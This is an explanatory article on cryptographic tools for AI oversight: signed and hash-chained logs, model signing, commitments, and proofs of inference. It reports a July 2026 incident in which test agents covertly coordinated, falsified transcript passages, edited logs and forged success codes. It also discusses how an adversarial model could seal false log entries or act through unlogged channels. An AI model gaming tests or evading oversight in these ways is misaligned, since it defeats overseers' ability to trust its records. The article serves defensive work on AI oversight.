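# Cryptographic tools for AI oversight and reward integrity

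## What overseers need to authenticate, and the basic tools

Cryptographic tools for AI oversight check that the data people use to train and supervise AI systems is genuine. Banks and web browsers have long used the same kinds of tools to catch forged payments and false websites. Overseers of AI need them because they seldom watch a system directly. A developer or regulator acts on a score, a transcript or a file of numbers, which very often comes from someone else's software running on someone else's machines.

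Four kinds of data carry most of the weight: reward signals, activity logs, model weights and evaluation results.

### The data that oversight depends on

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring process grades it with a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nothing in this loop checks that the reward is the one the designers intended. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, and also flipped a second term in a way that kept the text fluent. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. Someone could have caused the same result deliberately with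 a very small change.

Today the score often comes from a reward model, a second AI model that rates the first model's outputs, and another company may run this reward model. According to *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), such a provider could compute the score with a cheaper model, resend an old score, or attach a score to the wrong request. In each case, the customer receives only a number.

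An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, and its activity log is the record of what it did. The
harness, the program that runs the agent and calls the tools for it, usually writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed a single item in each of 115 logs, in some cases turning a failed software test into a passed one, and asked people whether the log looked altered. Panels of three, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered copies and 10 percent of the untouched ones, which suggests that careful reading is a weak defence against tampering.

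Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how a model behaves. Tiny changes to them can ruin a model. In the experiments of *GPUHammer* (2025), flipping one bit of one weight in a graphics processor's memory cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.02 percent. Such damage is easy to notice, but a swapped model is harder to spot because customers who reach a model over the internet see only its answers. Balan, Learney and Wood point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) that these customers may be getting a version that is cheaper to run than the one they paid for.

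People use evaluation results, which are scores from tests of a model's abilities or safety, to decide whether to release, buy or restrict the model. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to please human voters ranked second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between pairs of answers. The standard model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Readers had mistaken the first score, which nobody had tampered with, for that of a different model. Protection against such mix-ups is still rare. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the documentation of four large AI vendors and found that all describe their evaluation results, but none offers results that an outsider could check cryptographically.

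### Who might falsify it

An *outside attacker* is an intruder other than the system's operator or the model. The attacker has only what they get by breaking in, perhaps a stored log or a copy of the weights, and in bad cases a secret key.

A *dishonest operator* is the company, state or person that runs the hardware and may falsify what it reports. It has physical access to the machines, chooses the software, usually holds the keys, and decides which records to hand over. Designers of checks on training tend to plan for this adversary. Liu and Sharma (2026) designed *Training Witnesses*, a system for certifying training runs, to work even if the trainer has full user-level control of the training script, data, memory and storage. They assume only that the trainer cannot break standard hashes and signatures and, in the practical version, cannot forge or modify a small obfuscated program that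 does the signing.

An *adversarial model* is an AI system that acts against its overseers. It has whatever software access people gave it or it managed to gain, but no physical access of its own. The clearest case so far occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of a large number of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although they should have had no contact with one another. They wanted to pass the test by cheating and expected a grader to read their transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The agents also edited some action logs within their reach, but the transcripts did not come from those logs. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary under the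 same title that the investigators did not see the agents successfully edit the transcripts' source.

The same tool can stop one of these adversaries but not another. If the operator signs a log with a key on its own server, an outside attacker who edits the stored copy cannot produce a matching signature, so the edit is detectable. The operator, however, can write a different log and sign that. An adversarial model can get a false log signed too if its own process can use the key, but if engineers have put the key out of its reach, it is no better placed than the outside attacker. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the integrity checks in CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service, depend on Amazon being honest, so they are of little use to a customer in a dispute with Amazon.

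Ansari systematically asks "deployable against whom?" of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use. Ansari rates thirteen as adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but none as adequate against a state-level operator, with seventeen inadequate and three partial. These ratings are largely one author's judgement, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the drop in adequacy between the two cases. That drop is to be expected, because most of the mechanisms run on the operator's own platform and need the operator's cooperation.

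### Four basic tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256), and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different string. Some files must share a hash. Balan and colleagues give the example of 257-bit inputs, of which there are 2²⁵⁷, while there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. But nobody has a feasible way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If an overseer noted a file's hash last month and today's file gives the same hash, it is for all practical purposes the same file. The hash doesn't show who made the file or whether its contents are true. It also doesn't reliably hide the contents, since anyone who can guess them can hash the guess and compare.

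A *commitment* is a published value that fixes data now without revealing it, so that others can check it later. In the standard form, given in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a party takes a message *m*, draws a random string ρ and publishes com = Commit(*m*; ρ). One simple construction hashes ρ and *m* together. To open the commitment, the party reveals both, and anyone can recompute com to check that it matches. A sound scheme is *hiding*, meaning that com reveals nothing about *m* (anyone testing a guess at *m* would have to guess ρ as well), and *binding*, meaning that no one can feasibly open the same com to a different message.

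The AI developer Anthropic publishes hashes in this way for software vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found and that must stay private until the software's maintainers have had time to fix them. Its public ledger held 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry is a hash of a document in a fixed format, which Anthropic releases after the waiting period so that readers can hash it and compare. The commitment dates come from the company's own records, and Anthropic (2026) warns that a date can be earlier than the day on which it computed or first listed the hash. Binding prevents Anthropic from substituting a different document later but doesn't prove when it made the hash, so a reader who cares about the date needs an independent timestamp.

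A commitment also doesn't oblige anyone to open it, and it doesn't show how many others the same party has made. A developer could commit to ten models and later open only the one that did best. Anthropic's rule that a hash stays on the ledger even after the company withdraws the finding partly addresses this, because outsiders can count the entries that were never opened.

A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Under the usual security standard, an attacker who has collected valid signatures on many messages must still be unable to make one for a new message. A valid signature therefore ties an exact piece of data to a key, but it doesn't prove that an honest person used the key. A thief can sign with a stolen key, and the rightful owner can sign something false, or sign two conflicting versions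 of a log and show them to different readers.

These tools work only as long as the secret key is protected. The July 2026 incident showed this for the keyed hash, a close relative of the signature that uses the same secret to make and check a code. OpenAI's agents were taking a test that used a keyed hash to generate the codes that counted as proof of success. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate those codes themselves.

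A *Merkle tree* lets one hash represent a large collection. The builder hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, parent = H(left ∥ right), where ∥ means concatenation. Repeating this level by level leaves a single hash, the root. To prove that an entry belongs to the collection, the builder supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker uses these to recompute the root from the entry and compare it with the known root. The number of hashes in the proof grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. A proof for a collection of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on these proofs.

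The tree guarantees that an entry is present and unaltered under a given root, but a checker cannot use it to detect that an event was never entered. The checker must also get the root from a reliable source, because an operator who can give different roots to different people can show each of them a different history that passes the check.

### Checking that the tested model is the right one

Suppose a developer has trained a model and an auditor will test it before release. The developer saves the weights *W* in an agreed file format, draws a random string ρ of 256 bits, computes *c* = H(ρ ∥ *W*), publishes *c*, and has an independent service record the date. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends the same two precautions, a random value and an outside timestamp, for settling disputes over who owns a model. It also recommends that the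 parties fix the test and its pass mark before anyone sees the model in question.

The auditor receives the weights file, computes its plain hash H(*W*) while loading it, records the value and runs the tests. Months later, a question comes up about which model the auditor tested. The developer hands over *W* and ρ, in confidence if the weights are secret. The auditor computes H(ρ ∥ *W*) and compares it with *c*. A match means this is the file the developer fixed before the test, since passing off another would require a collision. The auditor then computes H(*W*) and compares it with the value recorded at loading. A second match means this is also the file the auditor tested.

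The commitment alone shows which model the developer settled on, but not which model the auditor tested. An auditor who reaches the model only through an internet connection to the developer's servers has no file to hash, so the developer can commit to one model and use another to answer the questions. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing commercial language models, starts with a published hash of the model that the provider claims to run. It also needs random audits and proofs about the computation to connect that hash with the answers customers get.

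The check also depends only on the exact contents of the file. The same weights at lower numerical precision give a different hash, even if the model behaves almost identically, and a change in anything outside the file goes unnoticed. Liao and colleagues tested a version of this problem with a generic proof that a reward model had computed a score. They made six kinds of substitution in the surrounding details, such as the request, the model version and the numerical settings, and the proof remained valid every time. A developer who wants the evaluation to count should therefore commit to the instructions and settings along with the weights.

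The two comparisons would have been enough for Llama 4. If LMArena had published a hash of the weights behind the second-place entry, anyone who downloaded the standard model could have seen within minutes that the files differed.

### Integrity, authenticity, completeness, correctness

People call a log or a score "verified" without saying which of several properties they checked. *Integrity* means that the data has not changed since some earlier moment, and a hash from that moment is enough to test it. *Authenticity* means that the data comes from its claimed source, which signatures are used to check. *Completeness* means that nothing is missing. *Correctness* means that the contents are true or, for a score, that it measures what people take it to measure. The basic tools work well for integrity and authenticity, but they do much less for completeness and almost nothing for correctness.

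Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which a log passes every check but may be incomplete. A firm's agent sends emails outside the company and keeps a signed log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one (a hash chain). The log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The signatures are valid in all three cases. Zhao notes that financial auditors have long tested separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded.

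Such gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had records with content missing for this or one similar reason. A signature would protect such a record from undetected changes, but the record would still be incomplete.

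Scores can also be incomplete. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena's ranking in the run-up to Llama 4. Some providers could test many versions and retract scores they did not like. Even if all 27 scores were authentic, the published one could still mislead if it was chosen for being the highest. If 27 equally good models take a test with independent, normally distributed errors, the best score will on average be about two standard errors above the true level.

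On correctness, Luck and colleagues studied audits in which a provider commits to a model and then proves, without revealing it, that it scores well on the auditor's data. They showed that a provider who knows that data in advance can choose its training data so that the model passes with over 99 percent accuracy but gets less than 30 percent on fresh examples of the same kind, even though the commitment holds and the proof is sound. Their remedy is to order the steps so that the test data is independent of the model and of everything that went into training it.

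The term "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" invites the same confusion. It means training on tasks where a program can check the answer automatically, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running a software test, and it involves no cryptography. Such training "inherits whatever its verifier gets wrong" (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*), and signing the resulting reward would only certify the error. Even an excellent checker doesn't stop someone from changing the reward after the checker has computed it.

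### Four ways to build on the tools

Sealed records use hash chains and signatures to expose later changes to a log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades them on a scale that runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained logs to signed ones. In a proof of computation, the party making a claim (the prover) gives mathematical evidence that a given model produced a given output. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to the intermediate values of the calculation, and the verifier checks a randomly chosen path through them. Zero-knowledge proofs also reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Secure hardware runs the computation in an enclave, a part of the processor designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it, and the chip signs a statement about the software running there. Re-execution means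 running the computation again and comparing results, often for only a sample. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the trainer keeps a signed record of every training step, and a few steps chosen at random are replayed.

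## The case for signed and sealed records

The first argument for sealed records is usually that they need little computation and storage. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, called their protected log "a computationally cheap method". *Agent Flight Recorder*, a 2026 design for sealing the actions of AI agents, takes a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record each event. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, measured calls to AI models that took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so even the quickest took over 20,000 times as long as sealing one event.

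Computing a hash takes one pass through the file, so it is practical even for a terabyte of weights. An overseer can then detect later falsification, provided that somebody other than the forger holds part of the record.

### Hash chains

A hash chain joins log entries so that each link depends on everything before it. Write eᵢ for the i-th entry and start from a fixed value h₀, for instance a string of zeros. Each new link is

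hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ).

Take an agent that logs three events while testing software:

- h₁ = H(h₀ ∥ "started the tests")
- h₂ = H(h₁ ∥ "3 tests failed")
- h₃ = H(h₂ ∥ "sent the report")

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to "0 tests failed". A checker who recomputes the chain gets a new value, h₂′, where the log has h₂. If the forger also overwrites h₂ with h₂′, the check on the third entry fails, because hashing h₂′ with "sent the report" doesn't give h₃. With a thousand more entries, the forger would have to replace a thousand more links.

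Someone who controls the whole log can easily change an entry and recompute the rest of the chain, because the hash function is public and the chain contains no secret. At *Agent Flight Recorder*'s speed, recomputing a million entries would take less than a minute, and the new chain would pass every internal check.

An outsider who wrote down h₃ before the change can expose it. To hide the change from that outsider, the operator would have to find a collision in the hash function, so that the altered history still ended in h₃. The outsider's copy of h₃ is called a checkpoint. The operator can still rewrite entries made after the latest checkpoint, so the time between checkpoints determines how much recent history is unprotected.

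The tests in *Agent Flight Recorder* show the same limits. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Grouping events into Merkle trees exposed those too. A fork, which is a second, internally valid history, went undetected at all ten positions until the verifier could compare it with a hash published elsewhere. These results follow from the construction, so they mostly confirm that the code works as designed.

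### Forward-secure logs

A machine can't always send a checkpoint to an outside party. On its own, it can still ensure that an intruder who takes it over cannot secretly alter entries logged before the takeover. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee (1997) named this property *forward integrity*.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version of Schneier and Kelsey's work, describes a logging method that changes the key after each entry. The logging machine starts with a secret key A₀, which it shares with a separate trusted machine. For entry j, it extends the hash chain to get Yⱼ and computes a keyed hash of Yⱼ under the current key Aⱼ. It then derives the next key by hashing, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

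An intruder who arrives after entry t finds only Aₜ₊₁. Hashing is one-way, so the intruder can't recover earlier keys or forge earlier entries. The trusted machine still has A₀, from which it can derive every key and check the whole log. The intruder can delete entries, but the trusted machine will notice the loss at the next contact. The intruder can't hide the loss by cutting the log short and adding a false closing entry, because that entry would need a key that is no longer on the compromised machine.

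Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once intruders control the machine, they can make it log whatever they want. They also say the scheme is unnecessary if the machine has a fast and reliable link to the trusted one, since it should then send each entry as it happens. They mention an investigator, Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for the same purpose. Kelsey later stated the main condition in a mailing-list message: such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*).

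That condition means the scheme does not protect against a dishonest operator, who can copy A₀ before the first entry, derive every later key and forge any entry. The owner of the trusted machine could do the same, because that machine also holds A₀.

### History trees and transparency logs

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the logger may be dishonest from the beginning. After every event, the logger must sign and publish a Merkle root that commits it to the whole log so far. Auditors can demand proof that a particular event is in the log, as with any Merkle tree. They can also demand an incremental proof, which shows that an older and a newer commitment are consistent about the events they both cover.

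Suppose an auditor holds one root from when the log had three events and another from when it had seven. The logger sends five hashes: one that covers events 1 and 2, one each for events 3 and 4, one that covers events 5 and 6, and one for event 7. The auditor combines all five to compute the newer root, then treats events 4 to 7 as empty and combines the rest to compute the older root. If both results match the roots the auditor holds, the auditor knows that the first three events are the same in both versions without having to read them.

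A classic hash chain may need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that a random event belongs to a log of 80 million events, while Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when the signing took place elsewhere.

The design still depends on audits, because a logger who knows that nobody will audit an event can falsify it undetected. Crosby and Wallach therefore require users to pass each new commitment to auditors immediately, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

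A transparency log opens this arrangement to the public. Its operator signs the top hash, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* calls the tree head, and anyone can ask for proofs and check them against it. The operator could still show different tree heads to different people, an attack called a split view. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) notes in *NovaFabric* that the Certificate Transparency specification describes this attack but leaves how to compare tree heads to later work. In NovaFabric's log, independent witnesses countersign each tree head, so an operator would need their cooperation to maintain two histories.

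### Signed model weights

Google (2025) describes AI models as "an uninspectable collection of weights". Someone who downloads a model can't tell by looking whether an attacker has altered it, so a signature from the publisher is valuable evidence that it is unchanged.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, formalised a common format for such signatures. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), it supports "any type of model format and models of any size". The signing program hashes every file in the model's package, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. The package can include configuration files and the tokenizer (which divides text into units for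 the model), so the recipient can detect changes to them as well as to the weights.

The signature covers only the files listed in the manifest. A publisher may include training datasets in that list, but a model can be signed without them. A lower-precision copy of the weights needs its own signature. In a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes that publishers sign these copies and tie signing keys to particular running instances of a model.

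Publishers can sign with an ordinary long-lived key or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training software first proves its identity, or its developer's, through a login service, then receives a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, which Sigstore presents as a safeguard against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. The log exposes such a release but doesn't block it, so someone at the company has to monitor it.

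Several large publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA reports that it signs each model version this way, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, lists Google's Kaggle among the model libraries adopting it. IBM has released signatures for models in its Granite family. These companies have an interest in the format's success, and their accounts concern signing, but signatures protect only users who verify them. IBM's *Signature verification* also tells users which IBM identity to expect. A user who doesn't check the identity could accept a replacement model that carries a forger's own valid signature.

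### Sealed logs for AI agents

A weights file stays the same after release, but an agent's log grows with every action. Three systems from 2026 adapt the same tools to agent logs, and they differ most in where they place the outside checkpoint.

*Agent Flight Recorder* stores each action as an event with eight fields, including the tool call the model proposed, the result of any policy check, the human approval, the command that actually ran and its effects. It omits the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. The recorder chains the events and, in the main tests, groups every hundred into a Merkle tree with root Mₜ. It then computes the hash Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁) and posts it to a public blockchain.

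The argument for a blockchain is that two companies in a dispute may never have agreed on whose server to trust. At the prices the researchers assumed, posting a hash every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With one event per second, this leaves up to 100 seconds of history open to rewriting. Posting every ten events cuts that to ten seconds and raises the cost on the low-fee network to about $23. The researchers concede that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamping service or transparency log may be better where both sides already accept an auditor.

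NovaFabric seals a whole run at once. It packs the records of model calls, tool calls and the software environment into a "capsule", signs it, gets a timestamp from an outside authority and enters the seal in a Merkle log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili ran ten software-release scenarios ten times each. The average capsule was 76 kilobytes, and any slowdown was too small to separate from the normal variation between runs. Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering tested: a changed field, a missing seal and an altered timestamp. NovaFabric is meant to let outsiders check a capsule with standard tools, but no independent verifier has tried this yet.

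aiAuthZ is a gateway that runs on a separate machine and decides whether an agent's tool call may go ahead. Each user message carries a keyed hash to show who sent it, and the gateway adds every decision to a hash chain. The decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala tried eight attack scenarios on 15 models, some of which attempted the dangerous action in more than half of them, and the gateway blocked every attempt. That result is a credit to the access rules more than to the log, since the rules simply denied those tools to the user in question.

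The log's links cover hashes of the messages, so the operator can erase private content later without breaking the chain. The operator has to arrange outside checkpoints by having someone copy the latest hash, which the gateway supplies, to a place beyond the operator's control. Kodathala acknowledges that without these checkpoints, a person with full access to the database could rewrite the entire log undetected.

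All three designs also convert events to a fixed byte format before hashing them. Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that without this step, an honest record can fail its check because two programs wrote the same event in slightly different ways. Brömme also warns that a compromised logger can seal a harmless substitute for what really happened, and the substitute will pass the check.

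### Hidden answers and fixed test plans

Test designers, unlike loggers, need to keep their data secret while also preventing changes to it. If a benchmark's answers are public, they can end up in training data. For subjects such as bioterrorism, the answers themselves may be dangerous.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions with hashes of the correct answers. An evaluator hashes the model's answer and compares the two. The answers must be short and in an agreed form, since a different spelling gives a different hash. They must also be hard to guess, which rules out multiple-choice questions. Adding a random string, as a full commitment does, would prevent guessing, but nobody could score a model until the test's owner revealed the string.

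Keeping the whole benchmark private avoids the guessing problem but requires more trust. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *P4Bench* that the public must then rely on the organiser to validate the problems, run the test, check the answers and report the scores. A commitment slightly reduces the trust required. If the organiser commits to the questions and answers before testing and opens the commitment when retiring the benchmark, outsiders can confirm that nobody changed an answer to suit a particular model.

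The developer may not want to hand over its model either. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others. The trial runs confidential benchmarks on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a protected environment, so that the developer can't use the questions to prepare later models.

A developer can also commit to its evaluation plan. The plan states which model version will take which tests, how many attempts it gets, how the evaluators will score them and what counts as a pass. Publishing a timestamped hash of the plan before the first test makes it hard to change the pass mark or drop an unfavorable result afterwards. As with committed models, the hashes should go in a public log, so outsiders can count the plans the developer never reveals.

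### Who can reach the key

A signature identifies a key, not its user, so the protection depends on where the key is and which people and programs can use it. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes, "a key custodian can sign a false capsule", and no later check will detect that it is false.

The least secure place to keep a signing key is inside the agent's own process, where a model that can run commands may be able to read the key or request a signature. NovaFabric has a separate collector program do the signing. That program can run as a background service beside the agent, in which case only the operating system separates them. aiAuthZ keeps its keys on another machine that the agent has no login for, so the model would have to break into that machine first. Engineers can also lock keys inside special chips, whose strengths and weaknesses depend on the hardware.

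Keeping records separate from the agent does not restrain the operator. aiAuthZ's keyed hashes use a secret that the user and the gateway share, so the gateway could produce a valid code for a message the user never sent. Kodathala accepts that such a record can convince the operator but not an outside judge who distrusts the operator. Having users digitally sign their messages would fix this but add more keys to manage. NovaFabric lets a company require two different keys for a sensitive approval, but one person may hold both.

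Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no long-lived key to steal. Developers must instead guard the login, or the training software that has permission to sign. The Sigstore project envisages automatic signing whenever a developer's code saves a model. This is convenient, but any program that can trigger a save, including an AI agent working in the training system, could then obtain a genuine signature on whatever weights it saves.

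### What each adversary can still do

Sealed records protect best against an outside attacker. If the log is forward-secure or an outside party holds Monday's checkpoint, someone who breaks in on Tuesday can't undetectably alter Monday's entries, even with full control of the machine. The attacker can still destroy data and write false entries from Tuesday on. A stolen signing key is worse, because it lets the attacker issue convincing new records until the owner notices and revokes it. All of this assumes that nobody can forge signatures without the key, which AI-driven cryptanalysis may test.

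An adversarial model faces the same obstacles as an intruder if it cannot reach the key or the logging software. But unlike an intruder, it is present from the first entry. Forward security protects entries written before the machine was compromised, and if the model can influence the logger from the start, there may be no such entries. The model also produces much of what the log records, so it can put a false statement into an authentic entry without tampering with the seal. It can also act through a channel that nobody logs.

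If a dishonest operator alone signs and stores a log, it can wait to see what an investigator asks and then rewrite the log to support its answer. Outside checkpoints prevent it from rewriting earlier entries, though it can still omit an event or record a false one at the time. To do so, it must decide on the lie before the next checkpoint, often before it knows what an investigator will ask, and keep every later record consistent with it.

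## The case for mathematical proofs of computation

When a log entry reports a computation, such as a model's answer to a test question, an overseer can catch a false entry by asking for a mathematical proof of the computation. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and each output comes with a proof that anyone can check against that commitment. If the committed model didn't produce the output, the operator can't feasibly make a proof that passes the check.

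Such proofs require the verifier to trust very little. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer, so a false statement can't pass even if the operator controls every other machine, a chip is faulty or the model is deceptive. In *Sable*, which describes a system for proving the outputs of language models, Solberg (2026) compares proofs with secure hardware, re-execution and statistical fingerprints, and argues that only a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone and lets anyone check it at any later time without the weights. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt can't replace a proof, because the party that signs it is the one whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

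Proofs would also help evaluators. They currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). If test results and later replies both came with proofs, an evaluator could check them against the same commitment.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A verifier can check a product much faster than it can compute one, using a method that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s. To test the claim C = AB, the verifier picks a random column of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. Take

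A = [[1,2],[3,4]], B = [[5,6],[7,8]], C = [[19,22],[43,50]], r = (1,2).

The verifier computes:

- Br = (5·1 + 6·2, 7·1 + 8·2) = (17, 23)
- A(Br) = (1·17 + 2·23, 3·17 + 4·23) = (63, 143)
- Cr = (19·1 + 22·2, 43·1 + 50·2) = (63, 143)

The results match. If someone changes the 50 in C to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145) and the verifier rejects the claim.

The verifier never multiplies A by B. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

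The check can miss an error for some choices of r. For example, r = (1,0) multiplies the altered entry by zero. Such a miss is unlikely if the verifier does all arithmetic modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p, and draws each number in r at random from the p possible values. A wrong C then passes with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in two billion for the prime in Solberg's system, 2,130,706,433.

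This property is called *soundness*: no feasible way of cheating makes a false statement pass, except with a tiny probability.

The prover has to fix C before anyone draws r. A dishonest prover who knows that r will be (1, 2) can change the second row of C from (43, 50) to (45, 49), and the check will still give 45·1 + 49·2 = 143.

### From one product to a whole model

In Freivalds' check, the verifier needs all three matrices. But a developer usually wants to keep the weights secret, and a large model has too many intermediate values for a verifier to read. The *sumcheck protocol* avoids most of this difficulty.

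Take the entry 50 in the example, which is the sum 3·6 + 4·8. Number the two terms k = 0 and k = 1. The factors 3 and 4 lie on the line 3 + k, and the factors 6 and 8 lie on the line 6 + 2k. The entry is therefore g(0) + g(1), where

g(k) = (3 + k)(6 + 2k) = 18 + 12k + 2k².

The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = 18 + 12k + 2k². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50, then picks a random value of k, say 5, where the polynomial equals 128. The last check needs only the value of each line at k = 5, and the product of those values, (3 + 5)(6 + 10), is also 128.

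A prover who claims that the entry is 51 must send a different polynomial. It might send 18 + 13k + 2k², which gives 18 + 33 = 51 as required, but at k = 5 this gives 133 and the verifier notices. Two different polynomials of degree at most two agree at no more than two points, so with billions of possible values for k, the verifier almost always catches the false claim.

Longer sums take more rounds, one for each binary digit needed to number the terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve. The verifier can check all the entries of a matrix at once by taking a random combination of its rows and columns, similar to the use of r in Freivalds' check. Solberg's system works backwards through the model, reducing a claim about the output to a claim about the last layer's input, then to one about the input of the layer before, until the only claims left are about the prompt and the committed data,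 including the weights.

The verifier can't look up a value that depends on secret weights, so it relies on a *polynomial commitment*. The prover turns the weights into a polynomial and commits to it in advance. It can later prove the polynomial's value at any point the verifier names, without sending the polynomial. Solberg's version doubles the length of the weights with an error-correcting code and puts the result in a Merkle tree. Changing even one weight alters at least half of the encoded data, so a modest number of random samples will expose a substitution.

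Sums and products don't cover everything in a neural network. Softmax, for instance, which turns scores into probabilities, uses exponentials. For these steps, the designers list the permitted pairs of input and output in a table, and the prover uses a *lookup argument* to show that every pair it used is in the table. A common form, LogUp, compares two sums at a random value Z:

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(t)/(Z − t)

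Here the aᵢ are the pairs that the prover used, each packed into one number, t runs through the rows of the table, and m(t) is the number of times the prover used row t. If some aᵢ isn't in the table, the two sides almost never agree. But the counting is also modulo p, so a false pair that occurs exactly p times counts as zero. Solberg's longest run involves about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so the system has to split them into chunks of at most 2³⁰, or about a billion.

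In all these protocols, the verifier sends the prover random challenges. The *Fiat–Shamir* step removes this interaction by having the prover compute each challenge itself, as a hash of everything it has committed to so far. In the matrix example, r would be a hash of A, B and C. A forger who changed the second row of C to (45, 49) would also change r, so a forgery built to pass with the old r would fail the check. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check, even years later.

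Without a live verifier, a cheating prover can privately try false statements until one gets a lucky challenge. A one-in-two-billion chance of success per attempt would offer little protection, since a single computer can compute billions of hashes. Solberg therefore draws challenges from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values and calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³. That calculation treats the hash as a perfectly random function and takes into account a puzzle that the prover must solve at every attempt. It covers only the protocol, so a mistake in the code could still let a false proof through.

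A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. More exactly, someone who doesn't know the secret could have produced a convincing imitation of everything the verifier sees. The basic sumcheck protocol isn't zero-knowledge, because each value the prover sends reveals a little about the weights. Solberg's system isn't either, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public. Hiding the weights requires random masks on the commitments and the prover's messages.

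### Why neural networks are hard to prove

AI models usually run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. On a graphics processor, the order depends on the software and on how many requests the processor handles together. The difference is usually negligible, but it occasionally changes which token (a word or part of a word) the model picks, and every later token may then be different.

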